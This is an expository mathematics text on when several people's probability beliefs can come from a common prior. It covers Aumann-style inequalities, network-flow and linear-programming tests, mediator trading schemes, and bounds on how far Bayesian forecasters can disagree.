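Most records contain no pair of sets that match exactly. Suppose Ada and Ben each hold a belief of either 0.9 or 0.1, and each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time. Whatever Ada believes, Ben might hold either belief, so neither person's belief is ever common knowledge. Each person's average belief is 1/2. Aumann's theorem does not exclude this record, but no information structure can produce it.

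To show this, Arieli and colleagues proved a quantitative version of the theorem. Let h(A) be the probability that Ada's belief is in A and the state is high. The observer can calculate it from the record by multiplying each belief in A by how often Ada holds it, and adding up the results. Define h(B) for Ben in the same way. Then, for any two sets,

−P(Ben in B, Ada not in A) ≤ h(A) − h(B) ≤ P(Ada in A, Ben not in B).

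For the right-hand inequality, we split h(A), the probability that Ada is in A and the state is high, according to whether Ben is in B. The part with Ben in B is at most h(B), and the part with Ben outside B is at most P(Ada in A, Ben not in B), so h(A) is at most the sum of these two bounds. Exchanging Ada and Ben gives the left-hand inequality.

If Ada is in A exactly when Ben is in B, both outer terms are zero and the averages must be equal, as in Aumann's theorem. Otherwise the outer terms measure how far the two events are from coinciding, and so how far they are from being common knowledge. When the two events are equally likely, the two average beliefs can differ by at most the probability that Ben is outside B given that Ada is in A.

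In the record with 0.9 and 0.1, let A contain only 0.9 and B only 0.1. Then h(A) = 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45 and h(B) = 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05, a difference of 0.40. But Ada is at 0.9 and Ben is not at 0.1 just a quarter of the time. Since 0.40 is greater than 0.25, the beliefs in this record can't come from one prior.

### Two possible beliefs each

Arieli and colleagues work out this kind of record in general. Ada and Ben are each at r half the time and at 1 − r the other half, with r above 1/2, and they hold the same belief with probability c. With A containing only r and B only 1 − r, the inequality becomes

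r/2 − (1 − r)/2 ≤ c/2,

or c ≥ 2r − 1.

Counting mistakes gives the same bound. A person is mistaken if their belief is on the wrong side of 1/2, which happens with probability 1 − r for each person. Whenever Ada and Ben disagree, exactly one of them is mistaken, so they disagree with probability at most 2(1 − r) and agree with probability at least 1 − 2(1 − r) = 2r − 1. They agree with probability exactly 2r − 1 only if they are never both mistaken.

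With r = 2/3, the smallest possible c is 1/3. An office could reach it by sending a wrong report to Ada a third of the time, to Ben a third of the time, and to neither a third of the time, whatever the state. Each report is still right two times in three, but the reports disagree two times in three. If Ada is at 2/3, she thinks Ben is probably at 1/3.

When r = 0.9, the smallest possible c is 0.8, so people with evidence this strong can't disagree much. Two people's beliefs can be statistically independent (c = 1/2) only if r is at most 3/4.

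### A chance for each pair of beliefs

So far c ≥ 2r − 1 is only a necessary condition. To show that it is sufficient, the observer has to find an information structure for every such c. *Coherent combination of experts' opinions* reduces this search to finding one number for each pair of beliefs.

Let f(x, y) be the chance that the state is high when Ada is at x and Ben is at y. A joint distribution of posteriors is feasible exactly when one can choose these chances, all between 0 and 1, so that

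- the average of f(x, y) over the occasions when Ada is at x equals x, for every x;
- the average of f(x, y) over the occasions when Ben is at y equals y, for every y.

If the beliefs come from a common prior, the true chances meet both conditions, because each person is right on average. Conversely, suppose the observer has found chances f(x, y) that meet both conditions. The observer can then build an information structure that produces the record by drawing each pair (x, y) at its frequency in the record, making the state high with probability f(x, y), and telling Ada only x and Ben only y. Given x, Ada's probability for the high state is the average of f(x, y) over Ben's possible beliefs, which is x. Ben's probability is y for the same reason.

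The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) fail at once, since f(0, 1) would have to be 0 for Ada to be right and 1 for Ben to be right. For beliefs of r and 1 − r, let the chance be 1/2 whenever the two people disagree. When both are at r, the chance must then be

1/2 + (2r − 1)/(2c),

and when both are at 1 − r it must be 1 minus this. These are genuine probabilities exactly when c ≥ 2r − 1, so the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Here are the results for three ways in which the reports might be related.

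| How the reports are related | r = 2/3: c | r = 2/3: chance of high state when both are at r | r = 0.9: c | r = 0.9: chance of high state when both are at r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never both wrong | 1/3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Errors independent given the state | 5/9 | 4/5 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| One shared report | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.9 |

There may be several solutions. For r = 2/3 and c = 5/9, the chance that the state is high when Ada and Ben disagree can differ from 1/2. If it is 3/4, the chance is 3/5 when both are at 2/3 and zero when both are at 1/3, and each person is still right on average. If it is 1/4, the state is certain to be high when both are at 2/3. An observer who knows that the beliefs are feasible may therefore not know how likely the high state is given both beliefs.

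The same equations come up outside the study of beliefs. *Existence of Probability Measures With Given Marginals* (Gutmann, Kemperman and colleagues, 1991) studies them for two independent quantities and applies the results to baseball. Each batter has an average hit rate against all pitchers, and each pitcher has an average rate against all batters. The problem is to find hit rates for the individual pairings that match all of these averages.

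### Why the inequalities are sufficient

For two people with more than two possible beliefs each, solving for the chances by hand soon becomes tedious. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera proved in 1995 that the inequalities settle the matter. A joint distribution of posteriors is feasible for some prior if and only if, for every set A of Ada's beliefs and every set B of Ben's,

−P(Ben in B, Ada not in A) ≤ h(A) − h(B) ≤ P(Ada in A, Ben not in B).

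They wrote this in a different but equivalent form. The prior need not be known in advance. If A and B each contain all possible beliefs, both outer terms are zero, so Ada's average posterior must equal Ben's. This shared average is the prior p.

To see why the inequalities are sufficient, we can arrange the record as a table with a row for each of Ada's beliefs and a column for each of Ben's. Each cell contains the probability of that pair of beliefs. The observer has to decide how much of each cell's probability belongs to the high state, from none to all of it. In the row for Ada's belief x, these amounts must add up to x times the row's total probability. In the column for Ben's belief y, they must add up to y times the column's total probability.

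In the impossible record, each of the four cells contains 0.25. The row for Ada at 0.9 must total 0.45, and its cell for Ben at 0.9 can contribute at most 0.25, so its cell for Ben at 0.1 must contribute at least 0.20. But the column containing that cell must total only 0.05.

For any finite table, one can prove the theorem by treating the problem as a flow through pipes, an approach that Arieli and colleagues mention. A pipe runs from a source to each of Ada's beliefs, with the required row total as its capacity. Another runs from each of Ada's beliefs to each of Ben's, with the probability in that cell as its capacity. A third set runs from each of Ben's beliefs to a drain, with the required column totals as capacities. The row totals and the column totals each add up to p, so the observer can fill in the table exactly when the network can carry a flow of p.

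By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the network can carry p unless someone could separate the source from the drain by cutting pipes with a total capacity below p. Let A be the set of Ada's beliefs that remain connected to the source after such a cut, and B the set of Ben's. The cut must go through three groups of pipes:

- from the source to Ada's beliefs outside A, with capacity p − h(A);
- from A to Ben's beliefs outside B, with capacity P(Ada in A, Ben not in B);
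- from B to the drain, with capacity h(B).

These add up to at least p exactly when h(A) − h(B) ≤ P(Ada in A, Ben not in B). Every pair of sets corresponds to a cut, so if the right-hand inequality holds for all pairs, the observer can fill in the table. When the two averages are equal, the left-hand inequality is the right-hand one applied to the beliefs outside A and outside B, so it adds no new condition.

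If beliefs can take any value between 0 and 1, the table has infinitely many rows and columns, and the proof needs a theorem about measures. Hans Kellerer proved a suitable one in 1961, and Strassen (1965), in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*, gave the version that Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera used. The *marginals* of a joint distribution are the separate distributions of its two parts, like the row and column totals of a table. The theorem says when a distribution with marginals M and N can stay below a given limit everywhere. If the limit is the observed distribution P divided by p, such a distribution exists exactly when

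P(Ada in A, Ben in B)/p ≥ M(A) + N(B) − 1

for every pair of sets. Here the distribution to be found is that of the two beliefs when the state is high. By Bayes' rule its marginals are M(A) = h(A)/p and N(B) = h(B)/p. Multiplying by p, and replacing B by the set of beliefs outside it, gives the inequality for beliefs.

### A mediator's profit

Arieli and colleagues also interpret the inequality in terms of trade. In their example, a good is worth 1 if the state is high and 0 if it is low. Ben owns one copy, and so does a mediator who can see both people's beliefs. The mediator buys Ben's copy whenever his belief is in B, and sells a copy to Ada whenever her belief is in A. The price is the person's own expected value for the good, so a person with a belief of 0.9 trades at 0.9.

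Neither Ada nor Ben expects to gain or lose from these trades. An offer to Ada depends only on her own belief, so she learns nothing new from it, and the same goes for Ben. If their beliefs come from a common prior, their average gains under that prior are zero. The mediator's average gain must then be zero too, because the trades only move money and goods among the three.

On average the mediator receives h(A) from Ada and pays h(B) to Ben. When Ada buys and Ben does not sell, the mediator has to hand over the spare copy, which is worth at most 1. When Ben sells and Ada does not buy, the mediator keeps a copy that is worth at least 0. The average profit is therefore at least

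h(A) − h(B) − P(Ada in A, Ben not in B).

If the mediator's guaranteed average profit is positive, the beliefs cannot have come from a common prior. In the impossible record, the mediator buys from Ben at 0.1 and sells to Ada at 0.9, making an average profit of at least 0.45 − 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.15. By the 1995 theorem, the mediator can find a profitable pair of sets for every infeasible record of two people's beliefs. With three or more people, the mediator may need more complicated trades.

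The profit can be very small. Arieli and colleagues give an example in which all pairs of beliefs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, except that Ada and Ben are never both below 0.1 or both above 0.9. The mediator buys from Ben when he is below 1/2 and sells to Ada when she is above 1/2. Ada pays 0.373 on average, Ben receives 0.127, and the mediator is a copy short with probability 0.245. The profit is therefore at least 0.001, which is enough to show that the record is infeasible. Without the two exceptions, the same calculation gives exactly zero.

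### Why checking intervals is not enough

In these examples the mediator buys at low beliefs and sells at high ones. The observer's task would be easier if it were enough to check such cases, where each set contains all the beliefs above some threshold or all those below it. While studying how best to provide information to two people, Ziegler found a condition of this kind by limiting how strongly their beliefs can depend on each other.

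Take a threshold a for Ada and b for Ben. Let h_a be the probability that the state is high and Ada's belief is at most a, and let l_a be the same for the low state. Define h_b and l_b for Ben. The probability that both beliefs are at or below their thresholds must then be

- at least h_a + h_b − p, and at least l_a + l_b − (1 − p);
- at most h_a + l_b, and at most l_a + h_b.

The lower limits hold because the high state has probability p, so two events within it must overlap if their probabilities add up to more than p. The same reasoning applies to the low state. The upper limits hold because the overlap in each state can be no larger than either person's share of that state.

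Arieli and colleagues show that Ziegler's condition amounts to checking the inequality only for sets on one side of a threshold. If each person has at most two possible beliefs, no other sets need checking, so the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. For beliefs of r and 1 − r, it again gives c ≥ 2r − 1. With three possible beliefs, an infeasible record can satisfy the condition, as in this example from Arieli and colleagues.

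| Ada's belief | Ben's belief | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 9/40 | 1/2 | 9/20 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 19/40 | 0 | 1/40 |
| 19/40 | 1 | 1/40 |

Both people's beliefs average 1/2. But whenever Ada's belief is 19/40, Ben knows the state, and he is certain it is high as often as he is certain it is low. The state is therefore high in exactly half of those cases, so Ada's belief should be 1/2.

The mediator can exploit this by buying from Ben when his belief is 1/2 and selling to Ada when hers is 9/40 or 3/4. These events always occur together, so the mediator never needs the spare copy. On average, Ada pays 0.47625 and Ben receives 0.475, which leaves a profit of 0.00125. To make this profit, the mediator has to sell to Ada at 9/40 and 3/4 but not at 19/40, and any interval that contains the first two beliefs also contains the third. Arieli and colleagues checked the remaining cases and found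 that the inequality holds for every pair of intervals, including those that do not start at 0 or end at 1.

The observer must therefore check every pair of sets of beliefs. There are 64 pairs if each person has three possible beliefs, and more than a million if each has ten. In practice it is easier to try to fill in the table. Standard network flow algorithms will either fill it in or find a pair of sets that violates the inequality.

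## What changes with three or more people?

A group fails if any two of its members fail the two-person condition, but it can also fail when every pair passes. Suppose a third forecaster, Cleo, joins Ada and Ben. The observer finds that each of the three is equally likely to hold any belief between 0 and 1, independently of the other two.

Any two of these people could have a common prior. Gutmann and colleagues gave a suitable information structure in 1991, in which the state is high whenever the two beliefs add up to more than 1. If Ada's belief is 0.7, the state is high when Ben's belief is above 0.3. This happens with probability 0.7, so Ada is right on average, and the same is true of Ben by symmetry.

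Arieli and colleagues show that no information structure can produce all three beliefs together. The mediator from the two-person case now sells a copy of the good to each person whose belief is above 2/3 and buys a copy from each person whose belief is below 1/3, again at that person's expected value. Each person buys a third of the time, paying 5/6 on average, and sells a third of the time, receiving 1/6 on average. The mediator therefore collects an average of 1/3 × (5/6 − 1/6) = 2/9 per person, or 6/9 from all three.

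We can see what the mediator might owe by dividing each person's beliefs into a low, middle and high third, which gives 27 equally likely combinations.

- In one combination all three people buy, and the mediator has to supply three copies.
- In three combinations two people buy and the other doesn't trade, so the mediator has to supply two copies.
- In six combinations the mediator has to supply one copy, because one person buys and nobody sells, or because two people buy and one sells.

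In the remaining combinations the mediator supplies nothing. The average number of copies supplied is (3 + 6 + 6)/27 = 5/9, and each is worth at most 1. The mediator is therefore guaranteed an average profit of at least 6/9 − 5/9 = 1/9. As before, a guaranteed profit means the beliefs can't come from one prior.

### The general condition

A *trading scheme* specifies a number a_i(x) between −1 and 1 for each person i and each belief x they might hold. The mediator sells a_i(x) copies to person i at a price of x per copy. If a_i(x) is negative, the mediator buys copies instead. The number of copies can be a fraction, and each person's trade can depend only on their own belief.

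Arieli and colleagues prove that a joint distribution of posteriors is feasible for some prior if and only if every trading scheme satisfies

E[a_1(x_1) x_1 + … + a_n(x_n) x_n] ≤ E[max(0, a_1(x_1) + … + a_n(x_n))].

Here E is the average over the observer's record. The left side is the money the mediator takes in, and the right side is the most the supplied copies could be worth. A scheme that violates the inequality guarantees the mediator an average profit, so by the theorem, beliefs are feasible exactly when no such scheme exists.

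To see that the inequality is necessary, suppose the beliefs come from a common prior, and let ω be 1 in the high state and 0 in the low state. When person i holds belief x_i, the state is high with probability x_i, so a_i(x_i) x_i has the same average as a_i(x_i) ω. Let A be the total number of copies sold minus the number bought. Summing over everyone, the mediator takes in E[ωA]. Since ω is either 0 or 1, ωA is at most max(0, A).

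This argument also shows that if a scheme exactly breaks even, ωA must always equal max(0, A). The state is therefore high whenever the mediator is a net seller and low whenever the mediator is a net buyer.

### Searching for an information structure

There are infinitely many trading schemes, so an observer can't check them one by one. If each person has finitely many possible beliefs, it is more practical to look directly for an information structure. Call a combination of beliefs, one for each person, a *profile*, and let P(x) be the frequency of profile x in the record. The observer has to choose a chance f(x) of the high state for each profile, between 0 and 1, so that each person's beliefs are right on average. This means that for every person i and every belief v,

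the sum of P(x) f(x) over profiles where person i holds v = v × P(person i holds v).

As with two people, the beliefs are feasible exactly when such chances exist. Finding them is a *linear program*, because the unknowns appear only in linear equations and inequalities. Standard software can either solve it or show that it has no solution.

Each equation concerns only one person. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2023) explains why no other conditions are needed. If the observer knew how often each profile occurred in each state, checking each person's beliefs separately would be enough, however they were correlated with the others'. The problem is difficult because the record does not include the state, and the same f(x) has to make everyone's beliefs right.

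As an example, take the two forecasters who hold beliefs of 2/3 or 1/3 and agree only a third of the time. They are both at 2/3 with probability 1/6, both at 1/3 with probability 1/6, and split in each of the two possible ways with probability 1/3. Let s be the chance of the high state when both are at 2/3, t the chance when both are at 1/3, d the chance when only Ada is at 2/3, and e the chance when only Ben is. The program has four equations:

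- Ada at 2/3: s/6 + d/3 = 1/3
- Ada at 1/3: e/3 + t/6 = 1/6
- Ben at 2/3: s/6 + e/3 = 1/3
- Ben at 1/3: d/3 + t/6 = 1/6

Subtracting the last equation from the first gives s − t = 1. Since both chances lie between 0 and 1, s must be 1 and t must be 0, and then d and e are both 1/2. So the solution already found for these forecasters is the only one.

### From a failed search to a trading scheme

If the program has no solution, the reason it fails gives the mediator a profitable scheme. *Farkas' lemma* states that a system of linear equations and inequalities has no solution exactly when we can multiply each equation by some number and each inequality by some nonnegative number, then add the results to get a contradiction such as 1 ≤ 0.

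Let a_i(v) be the number by which we multiply the equation for person i and belief v. Adding up the equations gives

the sum of P(x) A(x) f(x) over all profiles = E[a_1(x_1) x_1 + … + a_n(x_n) x_n],

where A(x) is the sum of the multipliers for the beliefs in profile x. To get a contradiction, we have to eliminate the unknown chances. Where A(x) is positive, we use f(x) ≤ 1, and where it is negative, we use f(x) ≥ 0. The left side is then at most the sum of P(x) max(0, A(x)), which leaves

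E[a_1(x_1) x_1 + … + a_n(x_n) x_n] ≤ E[max(0, A)].

Both sides are now known numbers. No other way of eliminating the chances gives a tighter bound, so the program has no solution exactly when some choice of multipliers makes this inequality false. If we divide the multipliers by the largest in absolute value, they all lie between −1 and 1 and form a trading scheme. The scheme is the *dual* of the program. This argument proves the theorem when there are finitely many possible beliefs. To cover beliefs that can take any value, Arieli and colleagues use a theorem Hansel and Troallic proved in 1986.

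In the example with two forecasters, the mediator can sell a copy to each forecaster who is at 2/3 and buy one from each who is at 1/3, at those prices. This brings in 2 × 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 1/3 on average. With probability 1/6, both forecasters are at 2/3 and the mediator has to supply two copies, which are worth at most 1/3 on average. The scheme breaks even, which again shows that the state must be high when both are at 2/3 and low when both are at 1/3. If the forecasters agreed any less often, the mediator would supply fewer copies for the same money and make a profit.

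### Why people may have to both buy and sell

With two people, the mediator needs only simple schemes to detect an infeasible record. In these schemes, one person only buys and the other only sells, a whole copy at a time. With three people, such schemes can fail to detect an infeasible record. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, Ada, Ben and Cleo hold independent beliefs, each equally likely to be 3/14, 1/2 or 11/14.

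Any two of these people could have formed their beliefs by Bayesian updating from a common prior. Arieli and colleagues show that two people can hold independent beliefs with the same distribution, symmetric around 1/2, exactly when the uniform distribution on [0, 1] is a mean-preserving spread of that distribution. The condition holds here because the low, middle and high thirds of the uniform distribution have averages of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, which are more spread out than 3/14, 1/2 and 11/14.

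All three together fail, because the mediator can profit by trading with them. If the mediator sells to each person at 11/14 and buys from each at 3/14, the mediator takes in 3 × 1/3 × (11/14 − 3/14) = 4/7. The number of copies supplied is the same as in the uniform example, so they are worth at most 5/9 on average, which leaves a profit of at least 1/63.

In this scheme everyone sometimes buys and sometimes sells. Arieli and colleagues checked by computer that no simple scheme is profitable, and a hand calculation shows the same. If all three people only buy, the mediator must supply every copy and never receives more than 11/14 per copy. If all three only sell, the mediator has no income. The best mixed scheme, apart from trivial ones that break even, sells to two people at 11/14 and buys from the third at 3/14 or 1/2. It brings in 2/7, but the copies supplied could be worth 8/27, which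 is slightly more.

The network of pipes used for two people helps explain the difference. The probability that a profile occurs and the state is high counted towards two totals, one for Ada and one for Ben. Each pipe linked two such totals, and every cut through the pipes gave a simple scheme. With three people, the same probability has to count towards three totals, but a pipe can link only two.

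*A Belief-Based Characterization of Reduced-Form Auctions* (Lang, 2023) shows that simple schemes are enough for larger groups in a different problem. Several people play a card game with one winner, and each privately forms a belief about their own chance of winning. A mediator sells each player a ticket that pays 1 if that player wins, but only when the player's belief is in a chosen set. Since at most one ticket wins, the mediator's income can't exceed the probability that somebody buys. Lang proves that, if the players' average beliefs add up to 1, a common prior can explain the beliefs if and only if this condition holds for every choice of sets. Simple schemes are enough here because each win belongs to one profile and one player, so a pipe connecting the two can represent it.

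### Independent beliefs in larger groups

People who have each learned something about the same state can still hold independent beliefs. *Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2021) gives an example. Three people each toss a fair coin in private, and the state is high if at least two coins land heads. If Ada's coin lands heads, the state is high unless Ben and Cleo both have tails, so her belief that it is high is 3/4. If her coin lands tails, her belief is 1/4. Either way, she learns nothing about what Ben or Cleo believes.

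The same method works for five people, but each coin is less informative. If someone's coin lands heads, a majority of heads requires at least two more among the other four coins, which has probability 11/16. If each person misreads their own coin one time in eighteen, they assign a majority of heads probability 2/3 after seeing heads and 1/3 after seeing tails.

Six people cannot hold independent beliefs of 2/3 and 1/3, each half the time, because a mediator could profit by trading with them. Suppose the mediator sells a copy to everyone whose belief is 2/3, at that price, and buys one from everyone whose belief is 1/3, at that price. This brings in 6 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1 on average. The mediator has to supply two extra copies when four people are at 2/3, four when five are, and six when all six are. These cases have probabilities 15/64, 6/64 and 1/64, so the mediator supplies 60/64 of a copy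 on average and pays out at most 1 per copy. The average profit is therefore at least 1 − 60/64 = 1/16.

Arieli and colleagues prove that independent beliefs with the same distribution always become infeasible once the group is large enough, unless everyone's belief is constant. The mediator's income grows in proportion to the number of people, but buyers and sellers increasingly cancel out, so the number of copies the mediator has to supply grows only with the square root of the number of people. For beliefs of 2/3 and 1/3, the formula in their proof guarantees infeasibility from ten people upwards, although six are already too many.

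He and colleagues give another limit, which doesn't involve trade. If independent beliefs come from a prior of p, their variances can't add up to more than p(1 − p). To prove this for two states, consider the average of the square of

ω − p − (x_1 − p) − … − (x_n − p).

Each person is right on average, so the covariance between ω and a person's belief equals the variance of that belief. The beliefs are also independent, so the average square is p(1 − p) minus the sum of their variances. An average square can't be negative, so the variances can sum to at most p(1 − p).

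The three uniform beliefs reach this limit exactly, because each has a variance of 1/12 and the prior is 1/2. Checking the variances alone therefore doesn't rule them out. But if the beliefs were feasible, the average square in the proof of the limit would be zero, so ω would always equal the sum of the three beliefs minus 1. This is impossible, since ω is always 0 or 1 and the sum can take any value from 0 to 3. This is a second way to show that the three uniform beliefs are infeasible.

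### More than two states

If demand may fall, stay steady or rise, a belief consists of several probabilities, and a single good is not enough to test it. *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris, 2020) extends the theorem to any finite set of states by letting an outsider offer bets. A bet specifies what a person gains or loses in each state. It must have an expected value of zero according to that person's belief, and it can depend only on that person's own belief.

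For each profile, the most the outsider could lose is the group's largest total gain in any state. Morris proves that the beliefs are feasible exactly when this maximum loss, averaged over all profiles, is at least zero for every choice of bets. If the average is negative for some choice of bets, the outsider is sure of a profit on average.

With two states, the only bets with an expected value of zero are purchases and sales at a price equal to the person's belief. Someone with belief *x* who buys *a* copies gains *a*(1 − *x*) if the state is high and loses *ax* if it is low. Morris's condition then becomes the inequality for trading schemes.

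The proof starts from an older theorem about bets between people whose beliefs about each other are known. That theorem gives a condition for beliefs and states observed together, but here the observer doesn't see the states. The beliefs are therefore feasible if *some* choice of chances for the states leaves the outsider with no profitable set of bets. We can treat this as a game where an opponent chooses the chances and the outsider chooses the bets. By the minmax theorem, the order in which they choose doesn't matter. If the outsider chooses first, the opponent's best reply is to make the outsider's worst state certain in each profile, which produces the maximum in Morris's condition.

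In this example, demand can fall, hold steady or rise. Ada, Ben and Cleo have each ruled out a different state and give the other two a probability of 1/2 each. The six ways of matching people to ruled-out states are equally common. For Ada and Ben alone, we can let the true state be the one that neither has ruled out. If Ada has ruled out falling demand, Ben is equally likely to have ruled out steady or rising demand, so the true state is equally likely to be either of these, as Ada believes. The same construction works for the other pairs, but it fails for all three people because together they have ruled out every state. The outsider can exploit this by asking each person to promise to pay 1 if the state they have ruled out occurs. Each person expects to pay nothing, but exactly one of them will have to pay.

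Lang and Li (2023) also studied more than two states. They extended the quantitative version of Aumann's theorem to any finite number of states and used network flows to find a complete condition for people who each have only two possible beliefs.

### How large the program gets

If n people each have m possible beliefs, there are at most m^n profiles. *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents* (Cichomski and Osękowski, 2022) notes this bound in a proof about extreme disagreement. With two states, the program has one unknown probability for each profile and one equation for each possible belief of each person. With k states, it has k − 1 times as many unknowns and equations.

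| People | Beliefs each | Unknown chances | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 100 |

Arieli and colleagues warn in a survey of their results that the program can quickly become very complicated. But it is often much smaller than one would expect from the table, because profiles that never occur can be left out. A record of 1,000 days therefore has at most 1,000 unknown chances, however many people it covers.

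The problem also gets smaller if swapping beliefs among people never changes how common a profile is. The observer can then average any solution over all rearrangements of who holds which belief and get another solution, so it is enough to choose one chance for each possible tally of how many people hold each belief. For ten people with ten possible beliefs, this reduces the number of unknown chances from ten billion to 92,378.

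A short record creates a different problem, because the program treats the observed frequencies as exact. Suppose Ada reports 0.61 on only one day, and that is also the only day Ben reports 0.64. Ada's equation requires the chance of the high state that day to be 0.61, but Ben's requires it to be 0.64, so the program has no solution even if they have a common prior. An observer with real data therefore has to group similar beliefs and allow for sampling error before concluding that there is no common prior.

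## How far apart can people with a common prior be?

A linear program tests one record of beliefs at a time, but some limits on disagreement hold for every feasible record. An observer can check these limits with a few summary statistics, such as the average squared gap between Ada's and Ben's beliefs. Breaking any limit rules out a common prior, but satisfying them all doesn't guarantee that the record is feasible.

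### The average squared gap

Let x be Ada's belief, y Ben's belief and p their prior. As before, ω is 1 in the high state and 0 in the low state, so its variance is p(1 − p). Arieli and colleagues prove that the average of (x − y)² is at most p(1 − p). They use the geometry of projections, but a little algebra is enough:

E[(ω + p − x − y)²] = p(1 − p) − E[(x − y)²].

This follows from expanding the square on the left, because the covariance between ω and a person's belief equals the variance of that belief. The average of a square can't be negative, so the average squared gap can't exceed p(1 − p).

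The gap reaches this limit if x + y always equals ω + p. This happens, for example, when Ada learns the state and Ben learns nothing, so that x = ω and y = p. With a prior of 1/2, Ada's belief is then always 0 or 1 and Ben's is always 1/2, so the squared gap is always 1/4. Sending Ben misleading reports would not widen the gap, because he changes his belief only in response to evidence that is usually right, and any such change brings him closer to Ada on average.

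The same arrangement also gives the largest average unsquared gap. Burdzy and Pitman use a 1980 result by Dubins and Pitman to derive a limit of 2p(1 − p), where p is the prior. This limit is 1/2 when the prior is 1/2. In *Maximal Spread of Coherent Distributions*, Cichomski (2020) proves exact bounds for powers of the gap up to the square.

Higher powers of the gap give more weight to rare large gaps, so telling one person everything and the other nothing may no longer produce the largest average. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, the prior is 1/2, and whenever the state is low, a coin toss decides which of the two people is told. Anyone who hears nothing raises their probability that the state is high to 2/3. The gap is 2/3 half the time and zero otherwise, so the average cubed gap is 4/27, or about 0.148. If one person learned the state and the other learned nothing, the average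 would be 1/8, or 0.125.

None of these arrangements needs more than four pairs of beliefs. Burdzy and Pitman conjectured that every feasible distribution for two people is a mixture of distributions in which each person has at most two possible beliefs, so four pairs would always be enough. Arieli and colleagues disproved this with a distribution on an infinite chain of pairs. *Coherent distributions* (2024) describes a measure of disagreement for which the best arrangement is a "ladder" of this kind.

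### Beliefs that move in opposite directions

The covariance between two people's beliefs is negative if Ada tends to be above the prior when Ben is below it. Arieli and colleagues show that with a prior of 1/2 it can't be lower than −1/32. Expanding another square proves this:

E[(x + y − 2p − (ω − p)/2)²] = 2 Cov(x, y) + p(1 − p)/4.

The left side can't be negative, so the covariance is at least −p(1 − p)/8, which is −1/32 when p is 1/2. Four pairs of beliefs reach this limit.

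| Ada's belief | Ben's belief | Probability | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0 | 1/8 | low |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | high |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 | high |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | low |

An office could produce these beliefs by sending Ada a report that is right three times in four and telling Ben the state only when Ada's report is wrong. If Ben hears nothing, he can infer that Ada's report is right, but he doesn't know what it says, so his belief stays at 1/2.

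The correlation has no such limit and can come arbitrarily close to −1, as Burdzy and Pitman note. This happens when the evidence is weak. Suppose two reports are each right 55 percent of the time and never both wrong. They agree only 10 percent of the time, so the correlation between Ada's and Ben's beliefs is −0.8. But both beliefs stay within 0.05 of the prior, and their covariance is only −0.002.

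### The probability of a large gap

An average can hide rare but extreme disagreements. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory predictions*, reproduce a short argument by Pitman that Ada's and Ben's beliefs can differ by 0.9 or more at most 0.2 of the time. Say that a person is badly wrong if they give the true state a probability of 0.1 or less. Each person is right on average, so each is badly wrong at most 0.1 of the time. If their beliefs differ by at least 0.9, one of them is badly wrong whichever state is true. Such a difference can therefore occur at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 of the time.

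Burdzy and Pal found the exact limit. For any g above 1/2, the probability that two beliefs differ by at least g is at most

2(1 − g) / (2 − g).

For g = 0.9 this is 2/11, or about 0.18. To reach it with a prior of 1/2, an office could pick one of eleven plans with equal probability, regardless of the state. Under nine of them, it sends both people a correct report. Under the tenth, it sends Ada a wrong report and Ben proof of the state. Under the eleventh, it does the reverse. A report without proof is right nine times in ten, so it leads to a belief of 0.9 or 0.1. Under the last two plans, one person is certain of the truth and the other gives it a probability of 0.1, so their beliefs differ by 0.9.

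The reason they can't disagree more often lies in how much their situations overlap. Let G contain all the situations in which Ada's belief is x, and let H contain all those in which Ben's is y. Suppose the overlap of G and H makes up a share a of G and a share b of H, and the state is high with probability e within it. Ada's belief is at most ae + (1 − a), even if the state is always high in the rest of G. Ben's belief is at least be. Therefore

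x − y ≤ 1 − a(1 − e) − be ≤ 1 − s,

where s is the smaller of a and b. The same bound holds for y − x.

If x and y are at least 0.9 apart, s is at most 0.1, so the overlap has at most a tenth of the probability of the larger set. The overlap is also no more probable than the smaller set. Combining these two facts gives

P(G and H) ≤ (P(G) + P(H)) / 11.

If no belief belongs to more than one such distant pair, summing over the pairs gives the limit of 2/11. Burdzy and Pitman proved this case. When a belief can belong to several distant pairs, the sum includes it more than once, and Burdzy and Pal needed a much longer proof that simplifies the information structure step by step.

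Two people's probabilities can differ by exactly 1/2 all the time, as when one person knows the state and the other knows nothing and assigns it a probability of 1/2. But they can differ by more than 1/2 at most two thirds of the time.

The maximum probability of a large gap also depends on the prior. A gap of 0.9 can occur with probability 2/11 for any prior between 2/11 and 9/11. For a prior p near 0 or 1, the limit on the average gap is more useful, because it implies that a gap of 0.9 has a probability of at most 2p(1 − p)/0.9, which is about 0.11 when p is 1/20.

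### Larger groups

For a whole population, one can measure disagreement by the variance of the beliefs that people hold at the same time. Arieli and Babichenko show that its average is at most p(1 − p)/4. If m is the group's average belief, the algebra used for two people gives

E[variance] = p(1 − p)/4 − E[(m − (ω + p)/2)²].

The variance is therefore greatest when the group's average belief is always halfway between the prior and the truth. A group with an even number of members reaches this maximum if half of them learn the state and the other half learn nothing. With a prior of 1/2, the maximum is 1/16. When there are more than two states, the same arrangement maximizes the sum of the variances of the probabilities for each state.

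An odd number of people can't be split exactly in half, and telling each person everything or nothing is no longer the best plan. For three people and a prior of 1/2, such a plan can achieve an average variance of at most 1/18, or about 0.0556. Arieli and Babichenko raise this to 14/243, or about 0.0576, by telling Cleo the state and sending Ada and Ben reports that are each right two times in three but never both wrong.

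Cichomski and Osękowski prove that, for g above 1/2, the probability that the two people who disagree most in a group of n differ by at least g is at most n(1 − g)/(2 − g), or 1 if that is smaller. They also report the largest possible average for this widest gap.

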